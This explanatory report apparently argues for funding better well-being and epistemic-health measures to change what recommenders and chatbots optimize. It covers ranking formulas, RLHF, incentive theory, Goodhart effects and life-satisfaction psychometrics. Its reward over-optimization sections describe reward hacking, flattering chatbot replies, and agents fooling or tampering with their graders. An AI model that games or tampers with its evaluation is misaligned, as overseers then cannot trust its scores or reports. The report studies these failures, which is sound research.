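# Funding better measures of well-being, trust and epistemic health to change what AI systems optimize

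## From measuring a good to optimizing for it

Companies build many AI systems by choosing a quantity, called the optimization target, and training, tuning or selecting the system to increase it. A social media feed built this way is good at getting clicks, replies and return visits, and a chatbot is good at producing answers that people rate highly. Clicks and ratings are cheap to collect because software logs clicks automatically and a rating takes a few seconds. The effects of the same products on a person's well-being, on whether people trust the right sources, or on how soundly a community forms its beliefs (its "epistemic health") can take months to appear, and measuring them costs money. A measurable quantity that stands in for the good one cares about is called a proxy.

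One proposal for changing what AI systems do starts from this difference in cost. A foundation or government would pay for better measures of well-being, warranted trust and epistemic health, which companies could use as targets, or at least as checks on their existing targets. The reasoning is that engineers improve what they can measure, so giving them more to measure should change what they improve. But a measure can exist for decades without any company using it, and a good measure can become unreliable once a powerful system optimizes for it.

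### How a feed and a chatbot get their targets

A feed has to put a large pool of candidate posts in order for one person. For each post, a machine learning model estimates the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

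X describes its "For You" feed in these terms in the notes to its ranking code, which it released in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The weights express the company's priorities. When X was still called Twitter and released an earlier version in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found a file that listed some of them. Taken at face value, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered for 75, as New York University's social media research centre reported in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*

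In an invented example, one post has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 27 = 0.077. Another has a 2 percent chance of each, so it scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 27 = 0.55. The second post scores about seven times as high, although far fewer people would like it, and the formula doesn't distinguish thankful replies from angry ones.

Engagement means a user's actions on an item, such as likes, replies, clicks and viewing time. Retention is how often users choose to come back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, describes the core of a typical ranking system as a weighted sum of predicted engagements, often with hundreds of further terms. Platforms have a solid commercial reason to keep ranking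 by engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over the next three months.

To make a chatbot, developers first train a language model to continue text, then tune it using people's judgments, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. In the usual set-up, the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a one-point gap means about 73 percent. The developers then adjust the chatbot, over many rounds, towards responses that the reward model scores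 highly. No human reads most of those responses, so the developers are tuning the chatbot towards an estimate of what raters would prefer.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see the timing of these judgments as the problem. They imagine a user who asks every week about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. The comforting answer, "They're probably just busy," wins each comparison, and no single rating penalizes it for letting the user keep putting off an honest look at the situation.

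### Four places where a measure can enter

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the claim that a company "maximizes engagement." Their scheme also applies to chatbots, with the reward model in place of the ranking formula.

| Level | What people decide with it | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether a team or the whole company is succeeding | Daily users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
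| Long-run experiment | Whether 6 to 12 months of changes helped, compared with a holdout group that kept the old version | Difference in daily users, views or quality |
| Launch metric | Whether to release one change after a test of one or two weeks | Difference in clicks, views or quality |
| Term in the ranking or reward function | Which post or answer scores highest | Predicted probability of a click; reward-model score |

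The requirements for a measure depend heavily on the level at which it is used. A company could base a goal on a twice-yearly survey. But a term in the ranking formula needs a value for every pairing of post and user. Nobody can survey people that often, so engineers would have to survey a few users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers.

Results at different levels can also conflict. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it had classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed the holdout group's. When Facebook removed many quality terms from some users' ranking, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A company that relied on a short launch test would probably have got both decisions wrong, even by its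 own commercial standard.

Launch tests look even less promising for well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom move attitudes such as well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. Funders should expect a well-being score meant to block harmful launches to produce mostly noise, unless companies run much larger or longer tests.

### The argument since 2019

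Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, argued in *What failure looks like* (March 2019) that machine learning widens an existing gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no quick way to measure success. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, which helps the persuader far more than the helper. Christiano expected that as society handed more decisions to such systems, the proxies would diverge from the goods they stand for. Police departments, for instance, would get better at producing a sense of security while hiding their failures.

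Christiano contrasts easy goals with hard ones, and one of his examples is improving someone's reported life satisfaction versus actually helping them live a good life. That should give supporters of the funding proposal some pause, because it treats a standard survey measure of well-being as the easy goal, a number that could rise while lives got no better. Christiano did expect people to cope "for a while" by improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions. Paying for better measures is an attempt to extend that period, which in his story ends when the whole system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct.

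Critics objected that any AI system capable of this much damage could also learn a vague goal, so developers could train it on human judgments of the goal itself instead of the crude proxy. A later comment on the essay, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"…*, replies that the model may instead learn to do whatever the people giving feedback will rate highly.

The debate was also about cost, which matters more to a funder. Training requires a lot of feedback, so the feedback has to be cheap, whereas people judging a finished system can use slow and expensive measures. A system that never trained on a measure has also had little chance to game it. Christiano accepted the distinction but expected the gap to be fairly small, since developers would design their training to do well on whatever they would later check. If he is right, an expensive measure stays useful as a check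 only while developers keep it from shaping the training.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, offered several reasons why people might not notice the damage and stop. An organization that gives up a profitable proxy falls behind its rivals. People who benefit from it lobby against regulation. It may also be unclear for a long time whether things are going well or badly. Better measures could reduce this uncertainty, but it is harder to see how they would address the competition or the lobbying.

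Jonathan Stray, who researches recommender systems, applied the idea to existing products. His 2020 post for Partnership on AI, *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, describes a procedure in which a company picks a well-being metric, ideally together with the people it affects, and finds a proxy that it can measure and also estimate for content it has not yet shown. The company then judges the responsible team by that proxy, perhaps writes the proxy into the ranking code, and keeps checking that the choice still makes sense. Stray's main example was Facebook, which in 2017 and 2018 told its News Feed team to pursue "meaningful social interactions" and changed the ranking to predict them. Facebook based its claim that such interactions improve well-being on earlier research into active and passive use of social media. Stray found no public evaluation of whether the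 change made anyone better off.

A year later, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) found a common pattern across several companies. Someone notices a problem and names it, engineers gather human labels and train a classifier to recognize it, and the company uses the classifier in training, in launch decisions or in the live ranking. This has worked for a variety of problems, but it takes months if not years each time and favours the problems that designers happen to see.

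Chatbots have brought the argument back. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being, with ordinary preference training left in place for work such as coding and summarizing. They would begin with voluntary follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. For training they describe three kinds of signal at rising cost:

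- Score each reply for behaviour that psychology links to well-being, such as helping a person tolerate uncertainty.
- Train a model to predict, from part of a conversation, how it will turn out for the user.
- Compare whole conversations by their results, and prefer those that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

Comparing results comes closest to measuring the good, but the results take time to appear, which makes them hard to train on. Scoring single replies takes little effort but doesn't show whether those replies improve anyone's life, a link that Anderson and colleagues acknowledge still needs validation.

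They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users would choose the mode and could overrule it. That is a fair answer, but it limits the idea's reach, because the people most drawn to flattery may be the least likely to switch it off. They also respond to the charge that long-term measurement is noisy and invades privacy. They argue that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which can shape people's lives without anyone auditing the effect. The John Templeton Foundation supported the paper, so philanthropy already funds part of this debate.

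Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google, make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on what users prefer now, at the expense of what benefits them later. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists using AI, in which productivity rose at first and expertise gradually eroded. Satisfaction ratings in the early months could easily have missed the loss. As a warning, they note that when recommender platforms moved from clicks to "long-term value", most defined that value as retention or sustained engagement, which can leave addiction untouched or make it worse. They call for new infrastructure to turn long-term evidence into training objectives, which is close to what the funding proposal would pay for. Both 2026 papers rely on other people's studies, and neither team trained a chatbot in the way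 it recommends.

### Four conditions

A measure has to meet four conditions before it changes what a system optimizes: validity, affordability, robustness under optimization, and adoption.

A score is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. Whether users follow a chatbot's advice may not be a valid measure of how good the advice was. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and others in which people readily followed personal advice from AI, but their well-being did not improve.

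A valid measure must also be cheap and frequent enough for the level at which a company would use it. Diaries and panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, are established ways to follow people's lives over time, but Denton and colleagues note that they scale poorly. Even with a large panel, it is hard to isolate a chatbot's effect, since it is one influence among many on how someone's year goes.

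Clicks are the standard example of a measure that isn't robust. A click is presumably some evidence of interest, but once recommenders sorted articles by predicted clicks, attention-grabbing headlines ranked highly whether or not the article was good. Companies added dwell time (how long a reader stays on the page) and later clickbait classifiers trained on human labels. Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to quantify.

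Adoption means that someone with power over the system uses the measure. Denton and colleagues observe that long-term evidence about AI's effects generally arrives after developers have built the model, and rarely informs its objectives, training data or evaluations. Most of the group work at Google, which gives their complaint some weight.

The conditions conflict with one another. Cutting a long questionnaire down to something a company can predict for every post makes it cheaper but probably less valid. A measure's robustness also isn't really tested until someone adopts it as a target, so a good record in academic surveys is weak evidence that it would stay valid in a ranking formula.

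### What a funder can buy

Funders can pay for a new instrument, meaning a questionnaire, test or classifier and the studies that establish what it measures. Instruments for measuring well-being may not be scarce, however. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, a short questionnaire, dates from 1985, and a standard from the engineering body IEEE compiles well-being indicators for technical teams. Stray advised product developers against inventing their own measures.

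Regular data collection needs separate, ongoing funding. It involves asking comparable people the same questions every month, ideally while recording which products they use. Stray pointed out that any measure that becomes a target invites gaming, so its useful life may be limited. A funder would therefore also have to pay for periodic checks that the score still measures what it used to.

The last thing funders can pay for is getting a measure used, which means building a model that predicts it, running experiments inside a company, and persuading a team to accept it as a launch metric or a term in the reward function. Outside funders have the least control over this step, because the company owns the code and its response depends on incentives that economists have modelled formally. Facebook's News Feed team got a new goal because Mark Zuckerberg decided it should. Even a foundation with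 an excellent questionnaire would have to convince someone in his position to use it.

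## What incentive theory predicts when a neglected good becomes measurable

Economists have a standard model for someone in Zuckerberg's position, who wants other people to do several tasks and can measure some tasks better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, call the person who sets the incentives the principal and the person who does the work the agent. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The model largely supports the critics. When tasks compete for the agent's time, a bonus for one draws effort away from the others, so a flat wage can be best even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

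The funding proposal amounts to inventing a good test of creative thinking and asking what the school would do with it.

### The model and a worked example

Suppose the agent is a product team that can put effort into engagement (t₁) and into users' well-being (t₂). The principal can't see effort, only a noisy score for each task. The team's reward is a fixed sum plus b₁ for each point of the engagement score and b₂ for each point of the well-being score. The team raises its effort on each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns. Knowing this, the principal picks the weights that give the largest total benefit after subtracting the cost of effort and the cost of exposing the team to luck. The best weights are

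b = (I + r C″ S)⁻¹ B′

- b holds the two incentive weights, b₁ and b₂.
- B′ holds the principal's marginal values, meaning how much one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the principal.
- S holds the noise variances of the two scores.
- C″ holds the curvature of the team's effort costs. Its diagonal entries give how quickly each task gets harder as the team does more of it. The cross term gives how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other.
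- r is risk aversion, or how much the team dislikes pay that depends on luck.
- I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1.

Without noise, the formula reduces to b = B′, so the principal rewards each good at its full value. Noise lowers the weight on the noisy score and, through the cross term, also changes the weight on the other score.

As an invented example, suppose r = 1, both diagonal cost entries are 1, the cross term is 0.5 and the noise on engagement is 0.1. The noise on well-being starts much higher, at 10, and the principal values both goods equally, so B′ = (1, 1). The matrix in brackets then has rows (1.1, 5) and (0.05, 11), and inverting it gives weights of 0.51 on engagement and 0.09 on well-being. The team's efforts solve t₁ + 0.5t₂ = 0.51 and 0.5t₁ + t₂ = 0.09, so effort is 0.62 on engagement and −0.22 on well-being.

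A negative effort needs some explanation. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without any bonus, and zero here stands for that unpaid level. So −0.22 means that the engagement bonus has pulled the team away from well-being work it would otherwise have done. (The formula holds only while actual effort on both tasks is positive, so the unpaid level has to be above about 0.65 for the cases below.)

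| Principal values | Noise on well-being | Weight on engagement | Weight on well-being | Effort on engagement | Effort on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 10 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Both equally | 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Only engagement | 10 | 0.93 | −0.004 | 1.24 | −0.62 |
| Only engagement | 1 | 0.92 | −0.02 | 1.24 | −0.64 |

For the principal who values both goods, cutting the noise from 10 to 1 raises effort on well-being from −0.22 to 0.18. A perfect measure would raise it to 0.67. The principal can also put more weight on engagement, because protecting well-being depends less on keeping that weight low.

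If the principal values only engagement, the better measure doesn't increase effort on well-being. That effort stays near −0.6 and falls slightly, because the clearer score makes it easier to discourage work that competes with engagement. In this example, better measurement starts to help once the principal values well-being about 5 percent as much as engagement. Even with the better measure, the principal would have to value well-being 78 percent as much as engagement before the team did more well-being work than it would have done unpaid.

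In this model, better measurement helps only a decision-maker who already values the good or has been given a reason to value it. A fine for measurable harm would change B′, and so would losing customers over that harm. Publishing a measure might lead to either, by embarrassing a company or giving a regulator something to enforce. That would be a real benefit, but it would come from politics and markets, and the formula doesn't capture it because it treats B′ as fixed.

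### How far an AI developer fits

An AI company has two versions of this relationship. Executives set targets for product teams, which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind. Developers also set a reward for an AI system in training, where the agent is software. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this reward to an employment contract, which always omits some of what the employer wants.

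Wang and Huang (2026) formalize the comparison in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an answer has many qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among them all. For a covered quality, the system behaves as if the weight were λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the developer's true valuation, r is now the weight in the reward, and λ is how strongly the reward drives behaviour. For an uncovered quality, the weight is only (1 − λ)w, so the system puts too little effort into it.

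This result follows almost directly from how Wang and Huang define the weights, and they credit its qualitative form to the 1991 work. The more useful lesson for a funder is that a system could still neglect well-being after a developer adds it to the evaluation, if its weight in the reward were small relative to the others. They also argue that evaluation will fall behind as AI systems use more tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need their own checks. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If Wang and Huang are right, one new well-being instrument would cover a shrinking share of what an AI agent does.

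Risk aversion fits the analogy poorly, since a language model has no salary at risk. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their analysis doesn't depend on it. If an agent can waste effort on manipulating a score, the principal has a similar reason to keep the weight on that score low. For an AI developer, r and S together are probably best read as the harm from relying on a bad measure.

The cross term matters more, and its sign is an open question for any real product. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the standard definitions, in which tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder and complements if it makes the other easier. With a cross term of −0.5 in the example above, the principal who values only engagement would get +0.62 of effort on well-being without intending to. Facebook's two-year test of removing quality terms suggests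 that quality and engagement can be substitutes over a month and complements over a longer period. A company that plans years ahead might therefore need less persuading than the example implies.

### Goodhart's law and picking the best of 100

The 1991 formula treats a measure's noise as fixed. In practice, the noise can get worse when someone starts to use the measure, an idea usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure "for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote both this version and the better-known one by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

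Strathern's version is too strong as a general rule, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a feed has 100 candidate posts and shows the one with the highest proxy score. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the winning score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives exact averages of 2.25 SD for the best of 50 and 3.04 SD for the best of 500.

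The winner's expected gain in the true good is that figure multiplied by the correlation between proxy and good, provided the two are jointly normal:

expected gain in the good = correlation × 2.5 SD

When the proxy rises by 2.5 SD, the good it stands for still rises by 0.5 SD if the correlation between them is only 0.2, which one platform has reported for a measure of its own. If the correlation is 0.8, the good rises by 2.0 SD. Anyone watching only the proxy would miss this difference.

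The best case for paying for better measures is that more selection is a poor substitute for a better proxy. The expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of options. The best of a million is only 4.86 SD above the mean, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.2 would yield a gain of 0.97 SD. A proxy with a correlation of 0.8 yields twice that from 100 options.

The loss in this calculation is only one kind of Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

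- **Regressional.** The proxy is the good plus some noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky ones. Any inexact measure has this problem.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the good over the ordinary range, but selection reaches extreme cases where the relationship is different.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the good. A teacher who changes pupils' grades hasn't taught them anything.
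- **Adversarial.** Other people, or other systems, have their own goals and exploit the measure to reach them.

### Heavy tails and gaming

The best-of-100 result assumes that errors follow a bell curve, where very large errors are extremely rare. Many real quantities have heavier tails. If most of a model's predictions about posts are slightly off but a few are wildly off, the top-scoring post in a large pool is likely to be one whose score is far too high.

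El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a measure as the goal plus an independent error and ask what happens to the goal as selection on the measure gets stricter. With normal errors, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, though the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates slowly shrinks towards zero. With a bounded goal and exponential errors, the goal levels off, which they call a weak Goodhart effect. With a bounded goal and power-law errors, which have much heavier tails, the goal rises and then falls until selection is no better than picking at random, which they call a strong Goodhart effect. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the top scorers are exceptional and strict selection works very well.

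Their rule of thumb for the dangerous case is that, with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than roughly the top half of the options can be counterproductive. Safely picking the top 1 in 100 would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no questionnaire about well-being will reach.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose users come to like whatever they have been seeing. The test used to choose the algorithm underestimated how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test score and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, which most social scientists would consider high. The algorithm with the best test score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available algorithm scored 56,539. Under the bell-curve assumption, choosing by a test score with the same correlation would have achieved most of the possible gain. The simulation isn't strong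 evidence about real platforms, and they don't present it as such, but it shows how little a correlation can reveal about the top of the ranking. Their theorems mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to remove.

Gaming makes a quality score even less reliable among the highest-scoring posts. Once people who write posts learn what the score rewards, they will produce posts that score well for the wrong reasons, and the data used to find the correlation between score and quality didn't include those posts. AI agents can also game their own evaluations. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cites an independent investigation in which much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

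### Experiments on reward over-optimization

The classic test of how far these effects go in language models is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

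The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. When the system generated n answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual output, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues based the formula on data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They link α to regressional effects and β mainly to extremal ones. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

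Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, worked no better in this experiment than stopping training early. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in methods that train directly on people's choices.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the decline to something much like the extremal effect. Strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of those answers. OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 made the public familiar with the wider problem with user ratings.

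In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much additional data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That formula explained 99 percent of the variation in their main test, compared with 57 percent for a straight line, although a plain logarithm did almost as well. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

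The gain grows very slowly. In the pure form of the law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to picking the best of many normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is essentially the best-of-100 calculation again. They also show that the allowed movement from the original model should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A developer who goes further risks over-optimizing.

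*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also supports restraint. It proves, for a stylized agent, that strong optimization of a proxy ends in catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however, optimizing even a proxy with little information can improve on the present. A mediocre well-being measure could therefore be useful as a lightly weighted term in a reward function but harmful as the main one.

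None of these experiments measured anyone's well-being. In the 2022 and 2026 studies, the gold model's scores define what is good, so the results concern the gap between a reward model and its raters. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between what raters choose and what people want. That second gap is the main problem for the funding proposal, and buying more ratings of the same kind wouldn't close it.

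Detecting a failing proxy would take a separate measure of the good, collected during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies AI for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training. The correlation stays near 1 while the proxy works and drifts towards zero or below when it fails. A developer could run the same check for well-being only if true well-being scores arrived fast enough to keep up with training.

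## The life-satisfaction question and what psychometrics can establish

The nearest thing to a standard measure of well-being is a single question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" Britain's Office for National Statistics asks hundreds of thousands of people this question, and they answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers have spent decades testing similar questions using psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits and states. The question's record gives a fair idea of what a funder could expect from a new measure after years of work.

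### Reliability and hidden relationships

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not measurement error. A simple way to estimate it is to ask the same people twice and correlate their answers. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. The correlation was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for net affect, which is the good feelings the women recorded in a diary of their day minus the bad ones. Measures of education and income are typically more reliable. Krueger and Schkade still thought the figures were probably high enough for comparing group averages.

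A retest also counts real change as error, since some of those women may have had a bad fortnight. Surveys that follow people for years can partly separate real change from error. The usual method splits the variation into a part that never changes, a part that changes slowly and a part specific to the day of the interview. Lucas and Donnellan point out in *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures* (2012) that researchers then tend to treat everything specific to the day as error, which makes reliability look too low. Their own estimates from four national panels averaged 0.72, according to *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*.

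Error makes relationships look weaker than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between life satisfaction and loneliness has a magnitude of 0.30, and the two questions have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. The researcher will see a correlation of 0.30 × √0.48, or about 0.21. Loneliness will then appear to explain about 4 percent of the variation in life satisfaction (0.21²) instead of 9 percent (0.30²).

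When a company compares answers to this question with its own logs, nearly all the measurement error is in the answers, because software records return visits almost perfectly. If return visits had an observed correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction, and the survey's reliability were 0.59, the true correlation would be 0.26. So measurement error explains only a little of why engagement and well-being seem loosely related.

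Random error is also fairly easy to reduce by averaging repeated answers. If one answer has reliability r, the average of k answers has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided the errors are independent and the person's true satisfaction hasn't changed. Averaging four answers that each have reliability 0.59 would give a reliability of 0.85.

### Validity and what people do next

Nobody can check a satisfaction rating against the feeling behind it, so Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, checked such ratings against behaviour. They used annual surveys from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, covering between 20 and 34 years, to test whether people's satisfaction in one year predicted whether they would move home, split up with a partner, change jobs or go into hospital by the next.

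The chance of each fell fairly steadily as satisfaction rose. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reported that only 10 percent of people who rated their job 6 out of 7 later quit. The pattern held when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person with their own average over the years, so it can't be explained just by habitual complainers moving around more.

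They also compared how well one satisfaction number predicted against income, marital status, education and other economic and social facts combined. The single number predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons, but most of the margins were tiny. For separations in Australia, the two models explained 19.3 and 19.1 percent of the variation. The single number's clearest advantage was for job changes in Britain, where it explained 4.4 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for the economic and social facts. Those facts predicted better than satisfaction with health in two of the three countries.

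These results support the life-satisfaction question only indirectly, because Kaiser and Oswald used questions about people's homes, partners, jobs and health. They also validate satisfaction by how well it predicts decisions to leave, so a platform could argue that high retention is evidence of happy users. That argument seems much less convincing for an app someone opens out of habit than for a job or a marriage.

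Scientific American mentions a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years. The review *Theory and Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Diener, Inglehart and Tay, 2012) concluded that life-satisfaction scores stay stable when conditions don't change but respond when they do.

Well-being measures may not be sensitive enough to detect small effects. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) averages results from nine studies of well-being and finds that unemployment goes with a drop of 0.39 SD, while having about 2.7 times the household income (one log unit) goes with a gain of only 0.16 SD. If nearly tripling someone's income is associated with so small a difference, it isn't surprising that ranking changes seldom move well-being enough for a launch test to detect.

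### Whether a 7 means the same to everyone

Measurement invariance means that people with the same true level of what is being measured give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists test it in stages, and comparing group averages requires the stage called "scalar" invariance. *The COVID-19 pandemic and wellbeing in Switzerland* reports that two sets of 0 to 10 questions, one on life satisfaction and positive feelings and the other on negative feelings, met this standard across genders and survey years.

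This kind of test detects items that behave differently from their neighbours, so it can't be run on a single question. Single questions also have problems that it would miss. Barrington-Leigh (2024) shows that some people use only a few favourite points on the scale, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so. This habit makes the benefits of education look small or even negative and has led researchers to underestimate the effect of income.

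Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, found a way to measure these differences. They asked 3,358 American online workers to rate things that were the same for everybody, such as how dark a grey circle was or how good "your" memory would be in a described situation. They used 18 of these calibration questions, with sliders from 0 to 100. Since everyone saw the same circle, any systematic difference in the ratings should come from how people use the scale. The model is

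answer = a + b × w + error

where w is roughly what the average respondent would report in the same situation. The "shifter" a moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the "stretcher" b spreads them out or squeezes them together. Take two people whose lives the average respondent would rate 60. With a = 10 and b = 0.9, the first answers 64. With a = −10 and b = 1.1, the second answers 56.

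Correcting for scale use barely changed the links between life satisfaction and factors such as income, marriage and religion. It did change several links with anxiety, because demographic groups used the scale similarly around 70, where average life satisfaction lay, but differently around 55, where average anxiety lay. Estimates of inequality in well-being changed most. Correcting for both scale use and response error cut the variance to less than half that of the raw answers, and about four-fifths of the reduction came from removing response error.

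In a quite persuasive check on the method, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and to give it in feet and inches. The standardized slope relating the two was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after it.

A randomized experiment avoids much of this trouble, because people who use the scale in unusual ways end up in both groups. But randomization doesn't help if the product itself changes how people use the scale. A chatbot that talks to people about their feelings every night could plausibly change what they mean by a 7. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about half of the variation in shifters persists over seven weeks, so scale use isn't a fixed trait.

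### Bond and Lang's objection

The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* points out that even if everyone uses the scale in the same way, taking scores at face value requires assuming that each step stands for an equal change in feeling. A step from 2 to 3 might be a much bigger improvement than a step from 7 to 8.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argued that without this kind of assumption, researchers can hardly ever say which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose that on a three-point scale, everyone in group A answers 2, while half of group B answer 1 and the other half answer 3. Which group is happier on average depends on whether the step from 1 to 2 is a bigger gain in happiness than the step from 2 to 3.

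| Value given to answers 1, 2 and 3 | Average of group A | Average of group B | Happier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | A |

All three scorings keep the answers in the right order, and nothing in the data favours one over another.

The ranking can flip here because more of group A answer at least 2, but more of group B answer 3. If one group were ahead at every cut-off, no stretching of the scale could reverse the order of their average scores. Products that help some users and hurt others are likely to produce mixed comparisons like this one. If a companion chatbot made most users slightly happier and a few miserable, its average effect could be positive or negative depending on how much the steps at the bottom of the scale count.

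Bond and Lang add a second difficulty, that people who give the same answer may feel quite different. If respondents can answer only "happy" or "unhappy", a researcher who assumes nothing about the feelings behind each answer can rank two groups only if everyone in one answers "happy" and everyone in the other answers "unhappy". Their companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, examines well-known findings on age, marriage, children, disability and national income, and none holds without assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

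Economists had thought this worry was long settled. An influential 2004 study by Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Paul Frijters found that treating the answers as quantities or merely as ranks made little difference to the results. But Fabian et al. (2024) point out that the two statistical methods usually rest on closely related assumptions, so their agreement isn't surprising.

### Replies to the objection

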